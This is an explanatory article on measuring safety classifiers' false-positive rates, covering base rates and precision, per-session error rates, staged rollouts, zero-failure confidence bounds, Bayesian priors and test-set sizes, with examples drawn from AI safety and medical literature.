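# Setting halt thresholds and sizing evaluation sets for classifier false-positive rates

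## False-positive rates, their denominators and staged rollouts

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for harm. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers alongside the main model so that, for example, someone who asks for help with a chemical weapon gets nothing useful even if the main model would have complied. When the score passes a set level, called the decision threshold, the classifier flags the item. The flag triggers an action, such as blocking the reply, escalating the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier, or passing the request to a less capable fallback model.

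A false positive occurs when a classifier flags a harmless item, as when a biology student asks how a toxin acts on nerve cells and receives a refusal. A miss occurs when the classifier lets a harmful item through. Lowering the decision threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. Google's guide to safeguards for developers recommends adjusting the threshold until the application is safe enough without over-filtering.

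*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a study of conversations that turn harmful over many turns, tested a classifier that scores words against a list of risky terms. At the lowest threshold tested, the word list flagged 59.3% of the unsafe conversations and 50.0% of the harmless ones. At the highest, it flagged 18.1% of the unsafe conversations and 4.9% of the harmless ones. A trained detector flagged 78.6% of the unsafe conversations and 5.5% of the harmless ones in the same test set. Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but misses more unsafe conversations, so reducing both errors takes a better classifier.

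A developer can first set the false-positive rate on harmless traffic, then measure how many attacks get through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this for most of their comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to extract weapons information. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted the attacks that got through. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a flag triggers. In their final two-stage system, a flag from the first stage only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier. The first stage could therefore flag about 5.5% of production traffic, because a false positive there uses some computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal.

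### Four rates from one table

Suppose that 10 million requests arrive, that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 950 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

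The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 9,999 of 9,999,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, 10,949 of 10 million, or about 0.11%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 950 of 10,949, or about 9%.

So a classifier that errs on one harmless request in a thousand still produces flags of which about 91% are wrong. The reason is the bottom-heavy traffic. There are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a thousandth of a huge number swamps 95% of a tiny one. If π is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate, or prevalence), r the recall and f the FPR, then

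precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to slightly under 0.01%, about a tenth of its assumed value.

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, guards against it by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. The effect is also large in measured systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that look for signs of an attacker taking over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which measures how well it ranks attacks above non-attacks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at the threshold under study. When they made up 0.1%, its precision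 was 0.4%.

Test sets tend to hide the problem because they usually contain many harmful examples. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on sets that were about half harmful. For social engineering (manipulating someone into handing over access or information) in English text, the service had a precision of 95.7%, a recall of 92.5% and an FPR of 4.3%. With the same recall and FPR but only 1% of messages harmful, the formula gives a precision of about 18%.

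The FPR depends on which harmless items are in the denominator, though not on the base rate. The agent detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", cases that resemble attacks without being successful ones. A developer who quotes an FPR therefore has to say which mix of harmless material it was measured on.

Writers also confuse the flag rate with the FPR, which is easy to do when harm is rare because the two are close. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% they measured on production traffic as the share of queries refused. Anthropic's announcement of the same system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the system flagged 95% of those, a flag rate of 0.05% would correspond to an FPR of about 0.04%. That gap is small, but the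 estimate depends on a guess about how much of the traffic is harmful. In *Persona Guardrail*, which describes the classifiers that guard Uber's customer-facing agents, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) state that block rates are useful for deciding where to look, but that measuring a false-positive rate requires labelled examples or independently judged samples.

### From exchanges to sessions and users

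An exchange is one user message and the model's answer, and a session is a series of exchanges. The false-positive rate (FPR) per session often describes users' experience better than the rate per exchange, because someone in the middle of a long task cares whether the session is interrupted at all. If false positives are independent and the FPR per exchange is f, the chance of at least one in n harmless exchanges is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At an FPR of 0.05% per exchange, about 1% of harmless 20-exchange sessions and 4.9% of harmless 100-exchange sessions would have at least one false positive.

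Independence is a strong assumption. A virologist who sets off the classifier once will probably do so again, because her next question concerns the same virus. If the average stays at 0.05% per exchange but every false positive falls on 1% of users, those users face an FPR of 5% per exchange. The calculation below also assumes that all users have the same number of sessions, that all sessions are the same length, and that errors within the affected group are independent.

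| Exchanges per session | Share of sessions hit, errors independent | Share of sessions hit, errors confined to 1% of users | Share of sessions hit within that 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.64% | 64% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.99% | 99% |

When false positives cluster among a few users, a smaller share of all sessions is interrupted, but the product becomes nearly unusable for those users. An estimate that assumes false positives are independent is therefore close to the maximum for sessions overall and far too low for the affected users.

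Errors cluster in practice. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* built 587 harmless conversations to look suspicious and ran its model on them. The model wrongly marked 731 of 3,683 user turns (19.8%) as evidence of harm, and 248 conversations (42.2%) contained at least one such turn. With an average of 6.3 user turns per conversation, independent errors at that rate would have affected up to about 75% of conversations. Even with this clustering, the rate per turn was too far below the rate per conversation to substitute for it. Tuzhykov found a similar gap between formats. The service flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations and 1.0% of harmless single messages.

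How false positives are distributed among customers matters more when repeated flags lead to a penalty. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a system sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block an individual user's identifier after what it judges with high confidence to be a violation, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. Twenty false positives spread over twenty customers would annoy each of them, but the same twenty at one toxicology firm could end its access.

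### The steps of a staged rollout

No single test gives a developer all these rates, so developers introduce a classifier in steps. They usually start with an offline test, then run a shadow deployment, then apply the classifier to a small share of live traffic, and then widen that share. Versions of this sequence are also common well outside safety work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general work on training systems by reward, puts offline tests and simulations first, then shadow mode, then a limited live trial, and full deployment only after the operators have tested monitoring and rollback. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-step version for new classifier models at Cisco that takes from several days to weeks.

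In the offline test, the developer runs the classifier on stored examples already labeled as harmful or harmless. Because of these labels, recall and the FPR are both easy to compute, which is true of no other step. Pal and colleagues use three pools: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples from live traffic. They require a new policy to pass on all three, and they exclude the examples that prompted a change from the set used to test it.

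The labels have to be very accurate. Swanda and colleagues call a labelling error rate above the desired FPR unworkable. For example, if the true FPR is 0.1% but 0.2% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful, a classifier that correctly flags those items will have a measured FPR of about 0.3%. Most of its apparent false positives will be labelling errors.

Even if every label is correct, the collection may not resemble real use. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a threshold tuned on one benchmark flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn sessions drawn from ShareGPT, a dataset of conversations shared by chatbot users.

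A shadow deployment runs the classifier on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The developer can then measure the flag rate on real requests, per exchange and per session, and see whether flags are concentrated among particular users. To estimate the false-positive rate, reviewers must still judge a sample of the flagged items. The denominator is the number of harmless requests, which is close to total traffic when harm is rare. Recall is much harder to estimate because the misses are scattered among millions of unflagged requests.

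Shadow running is good at exposing systematic errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic monitor for an AI agent in production, with one rule that looked for repeated boilerplate text. On the first day of shadow running, the rule misfired on a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. The field repeated legitimately, and the same false alarm would have recurred every day once the monitor was acting on its verdicts. The developers fixed the rule that day, and there were no alarms over the following 26 days. Counting repeated false alarms from a single mistake like this as independent events would misrepresent how much the developer had learned.

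Users don't see refusals in a shadow deployment, so they don't complain, rephrase the question or give up. Those reactions appear only when the classifier starts to act on a small share of live traffic. Software engineers call this kind of limited release canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running reliable services, defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment together with an evaluation, in which the unchanged part of the service acts as the control. The small share limits the damage. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles but receives only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Likewise, a classifier with an FPR of 1% on a 5% share wrongly flags 0.05% of all harmless requests.

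Google also advises running the trial long enough, and on enough traffic, to be representative. For a classifier, that means including users with unusual but harmless needs, such as virologists. A 1% share over one weekend may contain hardly any of them. The developer then widens the share mainly to gather evidence about groups too small to show up before. Each increase also exposes more people if the classifier turns out to be bad, so the developer checks its record before each one. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposed automating these increases, and recommended starting with a time-based schedule before moving to one based on statistical power or risk.

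### The halt threshold and the confidence bound

Each check needs a halt threshold, which is the count or rate of false positives over a whole stage at which the rollout stops or reverses. This differs from the decision threshold, which applies to the score of a single item.

A halt rule can stop a rollout although the true FPR is acceptable (a false halt) or let it continue although the true FPR is too high (a missed halt). In a stage with 1,000 harmless exchanges and independent errors, a rule that halts at the first false positive will stop the rollout about 39% of the time if the true FPR is an acceptable 0.05%. If the true FPR is an unacceptable 0.2%, the same rule will let the rollout continue about 14% of the time. Waiting for a second false positive would reduce false halts but increase missed ones, and only more traffic in the stage can reduce both.

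Engineers at Meta know the cost of false halts from experience. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe automatic health checks that pause or roll back changes to the company's software. Some checks ran on groups of machines so small that the measurements crossed their limits by chance. Owners stopped investigating alarms that were mostly false, and a check that people ignore protects nothing. Loosening every limit was no cure either, since a check that never fires catches nothing. Over a year of better defaults, measurement and testing against past data, the false-positive rate of the checks themselves fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. (Two senior engineers validated the figure by classifying 500 random failures, which suggests that its denominator was failed checks and not healthy rollouts.)

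The count from a stage is only a sample, so the true FPR may be a good deal higher than a low count suggests. A 95% upper confidence bound is the largest true rate that the data do not rule out at that level of confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reported such a bound for misses, not false positives. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of self-harm that its safety system had failed to handle. The study gave its bound as 3 divided by 600, or 0.5%, using the rule of three, a shortcut for samples that contain no failures.

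If the system failed in 0.5% of conversations, a random sample of 600 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate a clean sample would be even rarer. The true rate may well be far below 0.5%. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, so a developer who computes such bounds in many separate tests can expect the true rate to be at or below the bound in about 95% of them or more.

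The bound accounts only for random sampling error. Six hundred exchanges from 30 users provide less evidence than 600 exchanges from 600 users, because one person's requests resemble each other. A bound computed on a benchmark also applies only to traffic like that benchmark, so it would not have predicted that the classifier would flag every one of the ShareGPT sessions.

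## What zero false positives on a small test set shows

Suppose a developer runs a new safety classifier on 50 harmless requests and it flags none of them. The observed FPR is zero, but the classifier may still flag other harmless requests. The result is evidence against a high FPR, because a classifier that often flags harmless requests would probably have flagged at least one of the 50.

### The rule of three and the exact bound

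If the true FPR is p and the items are independent, the classifier passes one harmless item with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the rule of three. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and it becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a general formula that allows for different confidence levels, because researchers running small pilot studies may want a level other than 95%.

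The rule came out of medicine, where doctors often encountered treatments that had not yet harmed anyone. It is best known from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the 1983 article's example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The new one has caused none in 167 patients. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the new agent could still be much worse.

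The table gives the exact bound for several test set sizes, along with the rule-of-three approximation and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

| Harmless items, none flagged | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% |
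| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The rule of three always gives an upper bound that is slightly too high, but the difference matters only for small sets. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) limit the rule to samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which they wrote to remind surgeons that a series without deaths doesn't prove an operation safe.

The last column explains why developers may get a different bound when they check the rule with statistical software. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower end is also zero, and the true rate cannot be below that, so error is possible only at the upper end, where the interval still allows only 2.5%. The software therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n because ln 0.025 is about −3.7. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence”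 when the numerator is zero*, part of the manual for a statistics program, points out that such an interval really has 97.5% confidence, and that asking for a "90%" interval produces the 95% bound. Either figure is fine if the developer says which one it is. Writers do confuse the two. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, for example, describes 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

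A bound also applies only to the unit that the developer counted. The blog post *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses the example of proofreading. Finding no typos in 200 pages bounds the share of pages with typos at 1.5%. Finding none in 200 sentences gives the same bound only for sentences, which is a much weaker claim about the book. Similarly, 300 harmless exchanges without a false positive bound the FPR per exchange at 1%. If errors are independent, the classifier could still interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-exchange sessions.

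### How often a poor classifier gets a clean result

The same formula gives the chance that a classifier with a known FPR gets through a test without a false positive. These are calculations from (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True FPR | 50 items | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 4.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
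| 0.5% | 77.8% | 60.6% | 22.2% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 74.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred will produce no false positives on a test of 50 harmless requests about 60% of the time. If a company received a million harmless requests a day, that classifier would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistical paper on rare events, makes the same calculation for a true rate of 0.5% and 1,000 trials. The observed rate is zero in about 0.67% of such runs, so observing no false positives does not prove that the true rate is zero.

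Requiring zero false positives can also reject good classifiers. A developer needs to test 299 harmless items without a false positive to show an FPR below 1% with 95% confidence. A classifier with an FPR of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would classify all 299 correctly only about 22% of the time. The section "How many examples a claim about a classifier needs" covers tests that allow some errors.

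The table also shows how poorly a small test separates good classifiers from bad ones. On 50 items, a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% gets a clean result 95.1% of the time, and one with an FPR of 1% gets it 60.5% of the time, so the better classifier is only about 1.6 times as likely to get a clean result. With 300 items, it is about 15 times as likely.

### The weight of a clean result against a single failure

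Kaur's July 2026 preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses ratios like these to measure how much evidence a clean result provides in red teaming, where testers give a model hostile prompts and count its harmful outputs. Kaur compares the hypothesis of an elevated rate of harmful outputs with that of an acceptable rate half as high, because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the elevated rate divided by its chance under the acceptable rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

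For n prompts without a harmful output, the ratio is

[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable one is 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at the elevated rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, the same result lowers it to about 7%. A clean result on a fixed number of prompts is therefore weaker evidence against the elevated rate when the event is rarer.

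Kaur also reports a "false-certification probability", the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful outputs produces none in the test. At a true rate of 0.1%, this is 73.1% for the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public benchmark, and 59.4% for AdvBench's 520. These figures don't give the probability that a model with a clean result has a true rate of 0.1%, which also depends on how common such models are.

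If a test of 520 prompts produces exactly one harmful output, the likelihood ratio for an elevated rate of 0.1% against an acceptable rate of 0.05% is 1.54. This raises the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 61%, a larger change than the fall to 44% after a clean result. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.133%. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Because the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, the elevated rate at which the two are equal is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts, so a test ten times as large reduces it to a tenth.

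Kaur presents the other side of the crossing as good news for benchmarks because, at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This comparison is easy to misread because both results are evidence of safety. A tester would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so seeing just one favours the lower rate. By Kaur's formula, a single failure favours the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the elevated rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

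The same arithmetic applies to false positives, with harmless requests in place of hostile prompts and wrongful flags in place of harmful outputs. XSTest, one of the eight test suites in Kaur's comparison, measures something close to this, since it includes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer. By Kaur's figures, a system that errs on 1% of such prompts would get through all 250 without an error 8.1% of the time, and one that errs on 0.1% would do so 77.9% of the time.

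Kaur's warnings about catastrophic harms apply less well to false positives. A reproduced harmful output proves that the model can produce it, which matters a great deal if the output is a usable weapons recipe. A single false positive proves only that the FPR is above zero, which was already expected. Kaur also argues that no feasible benchmark can certify the rarest harms. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%. But the FPRs that developers care about, such as 0.1% or 0.05%, are well above that limit, and ordinary traffic supplies an enormous number of harmless requests.

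The required strength of evidence also depends on the harm an error would do. Kaur bases it on how harmful it would be to deploy an unsafe model compared with delaying unnecessarily. Wrongly refusing a student does far less harm than helping someone build a weapon, and a developer can reverse a rollout. It is therefore reasonable to accept weaker evidence about false positives than about catastrophic failures.

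### Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

A likelihood ratio updates existing odds. A full Bayesian analysis does the same for every possible value of the FPR at once. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the developer believed before the test, and combines it with the results to get a posterior distribution.

The beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient prior for a rate. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and using it is like having already seen *a* false positives in *a* + *b* harmless items. After *n* more harmless items with no false positives, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

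The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every FPR from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a clean test it becomes Beta(1, n + 1). Its mean is 1/(n + 2), and 95% of its probability lies below about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard way to express ignorance and puts more weight near 0 and 100%. After a clean test it becomes Beta(0.5, n + 0.5), with a mean of 0.5/(n + 1). For 50 clean items, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1.9% and a 95% limit of 5.7%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 1.0% and 3.8%.

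Two supposedly neutral priors thus give means that differ by a factor of about two. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, see the uniform prior's agreement with the rule of three as a reason to prefer it. However, both priors are symmetric, so they assign a 50% probability to rates above one half. No developer about to release a classifier thinks there is an even chance that it flags most harmless requests. Winkler and colleagues therefore conclude that people should use informative priors, which reflect what they know.

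The prior in the contrast-agent example has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and assumes a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution that fits these assumptions is roughly equivalent to having already observed 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with an upper limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

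This sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the prior, since the 167 patients are the same. Winkler and colleagues vary the strength of the prior from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, and the 95% limit never exceeds 0.4%. But they always keep the prior mean at 0.15%, so they don't test a prior that would suit someone who suspects the new agent is worse than the old one.

The same difficulty arises with classifiers. Suppose the previous version had an FPR of 0.1% and the developer uses Beta(1, 999) as the prior for the new one. Fifty test items with no false positives then lower the mean from 0.1% to 0.095%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the belief that the new classifier resembles the old one, which is often what is in dispute. An informative prior is useful for the developer's own decisions, but an outsider who doesn't share it has good reason to ask for the count and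 the bound as well.

Statisticians also disagree about whether the prior should give some probability to a rate of exactly zero. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes a way to do so. The idea suits a universal law better than a safety classifier, since even good classifiers have some false positives on open-ended traffic. If a developer gave a 50% probability to an FPR of exactly zero and spread the rest uniformly over all other rates, seeing no false positives on 50 benign items would raise that 50% to 98%, but this confidence would come from an unrealistic prior.

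### When to use a bound and when to use an estimate

An upper bound is the right figure for claiming that the FPR is no higher than some limit, but using it as a best guess causes problems. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject through a case where this happened. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, which had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Roughly one baby in 250,000 had the disorder. To find the probability that she was ill, the family needed the test's FPR.

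The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, which implies a probability of illness below 2%. An informative prior based on expert advice gave a posterior mean of 1/14,000, or 0.007%, which implies a probability of 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate, although it seems cautious, made the illness look less likely than it was. Winkler and colleagues argue that people should state what they believe about the rate and be cautious only when making the decision.

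Safety teams meet the same problem when they ask how seriously to take a flag. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 95%, and the classifier has had no false positives on 3,000 harmless items. The precision that the team calculates depends heavily on which summary of those 3,000 items it uses:

| Summary of 0 false positives in 3,000 | FPR used | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 100% |
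| 2/(5n), explained below | 0.013% | 42% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 0.017% | 36% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.033% | 22% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.10% | 9% |

A team that uses the bound would believe that 91% of flags are wrong and might stop investigating them, while a team that uses the observed rate would believe every flag and might suspend innocent customers.

The 2/(5n) in the table comes from *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, in which Quigley, Revie and Dawson wanted a less pessimistic figure than the rule of three. They suggest using 2/(5n) when no events have been observed and the observed rate otherwise. The formula approximates a minimax estimate, which minimizes the largest expected error. If the true rate were 2/(5n), a test would produce no false positives about two times in three, compared with one time in twenty if the rate were 3/n.

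Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital that changed how it manages sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). Nationally, about 1% of the deaths were avoidable. After the change, the hospital had no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, and 2/(5n) gives an estimate of 0.8%. They conclude that the new procedure reduced the risk.

That conclusion goes too far. If the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had no preventable deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time. The formula gives a figure below 1% whenever there are more than 40 cases and no events. If a developer replaced a classifier with another that had the same 1% FPR and tested the new one on 41 items, the formula would wrongly indicate an improvement about two times in three. The estimate is reasonable as a single best guess, but it cannot show that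 one classifier is better than another.

Quigley and colleagues make a stronger case against combining bounds. Suppose a request passes through five classifiers, each with no false positives on its own 300 independent items. Adding the five bounds gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of harmless requests flagged. But if each classifier had an FPR of 1%, the chance of five clean results would be less than one in a million. Taken together, the 1,500 results bound the sum of the five rates at about 1%.

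A developer therefore wants a bound when promising a customer that the FPR is below a limit, or when deciding whether a classifier is safe enough to switch on. An estimate is better for predicting support costs, the precision of flags or the number of users affected. Treating a bound as an estimate can overstate the rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses 3/n to assign frequencies to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

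The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3 on the expected number of false positives in the next n harmless items. Tuyl and colleagues (2009) point out that the actual number also varies by chance, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for forecasting it. With a uniform prior and a large test set, the chance of k false positives in those n items is about (1/2)^(k+1). The chance of three or fewer is therefore about 94%, and the chance of four or fewer is about 97%. The chance of at least one is about 50%, so a false positive soon after a clean test is no sign that the test was faulty.

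### What the bound assumes

All these calculations treat the items as independent. Test sets often contain many versions of a few templates, and a classifier that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur recommends reporting the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ measures how correlated results are within a template. With 25 items per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 items carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3.4% instead of 1%.

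Kaur calls this substitution a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own error rate. Under that model, the bound for 300 clean items from 12 such templates is about 2%. If all the versions of a template always passed or failed together, the 300 items would count as only 12, and the bound would be 22%.

Running the same prompt several times doesn't help much either. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports problems with 4 of 328 prompts, each sampled five times. The 1,640 answers are not independent trials. The card also doesn't give the number of bad answers, so readers cannot work out the rate per answer.

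The items must also come from the population the claim is about. Suppose 2% of real requests concern virology, the classifier flags half of them, and the test set contains none. The true FPR is then at least 1%, and adding more test items that don't concern virology would not reveal it. Kaur found that prompts in two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real user queries.

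The labels have to be correct. A clean result can be misleading if harmless items have been labelled harmful, because those items drop out of the FPR calculation and tend to be the borderline cases that a classifier is most likely to flag. The risk is greatest when reviewers label an item after seeing that the classifier flagged it, since they can explain away each false positive as a correct detection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any zero count to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. For a classifier, that means asking who labelled the items and whether they knew the classifier's decisions.

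Finally, the developer must choose the classifier and its decision threshold before seeing the test results. Any classifier will show zero false positives if the developer raises the threshold until the last one disappears (see "Evidence from curated test sets"). Testing several classifiers and choosing the best also makes a zero more likely. A single classifier with an FPR of 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing no false positives on 300 items. If a developer tries ten such classifiers and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one produces no false positives is about 40%.

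## How many examples a claim about a classifier needs

A developer has to decide what to claim about a classifier before deciding how many examples to collect. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% can take as few as 2,995 harmless items, while estimating an FPR of about 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes around 100,000. Comparing two versions or measuring recall requires different calculations. Sizes below without a source are calculated assuming independent, correctly labelled items and, for limits, 95% one-sided confidence.

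### Claiming that the FPR is below a limit

The smallest test allows no false positives. The developer picks a limit L and collects enough harmless items that a classifier exactly at the limit would get a clean result no more than 5% of the time. By the formula in "What zero false positives on a small test set shows", this requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L).

The answer is 299 items for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. Halving the limit doubles the test.

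Other authors may give larger figures because they use two-sided intervals. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. To show that the classifier marks fewer than 1% of critical messages as routine, Bayizere requires 368 critical messages with none marked routine, compared with 299 for the one-sided test.

As the previous section showed, a classifier with half the permitted FPR passes a zero-failure test only about 22% of the time. The developer can improve its chances by allowing some false positives and testing more items. If the test allows c false positives, n must be large enough that

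Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The left side is the chance that a classifier exactly at the limit produces c false positives or fewer. For a limit of 0.1%, the exact sizes are:

| False positives allowed | Harmless items needed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.01% |
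|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A classifier at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing each of the five tests. The extra items in the larger tests only raise the chance that a classifier below the limit passes. To give a classifier at half the limit an 80% chance of passing, the developer has to allow 12 false positives, since allowing 11 gives it a 79% chance. The number of items needed is almost exactly inversely proportional to the limit, so the test that allows 12 false positives takes about 1,940 items for a limit of 1% and about 38,900 for 0.05%.

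The right test size therefore depends on how good the developer thinks the classifier is. If its FPR is probably near 0.01%, 4,742 items with one allowed false positive will usually be enough. If it is near 0.08%, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 144,000 items, because the test has to distinguish 0.08% from 0.1%. Bayizere's sizes show the same effect. For the 1% limit on critical messages marked routine, an 80% chance of passing takes 720 messages if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470 if it is 0.5%. The developer can reasonably base this guess on an earlier version's record. A wrong guess makes the test larger than necessary or likely to fail, but it can't make the claim false.

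The developer has to choose the number of allowed false positives before testing starts. Suppose the developer tests 2,995 items, finds one false positive, and then extends the test to 4,742 items, since a test of that size allows one. A classifier with an FPR of exactly 0.1% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. "Checking the rate repeatedly while traffic arrives" covers rules that permit such extensions, and "Setting the halt threshold for one rollout stage" covers the counts that should stop a live stage.

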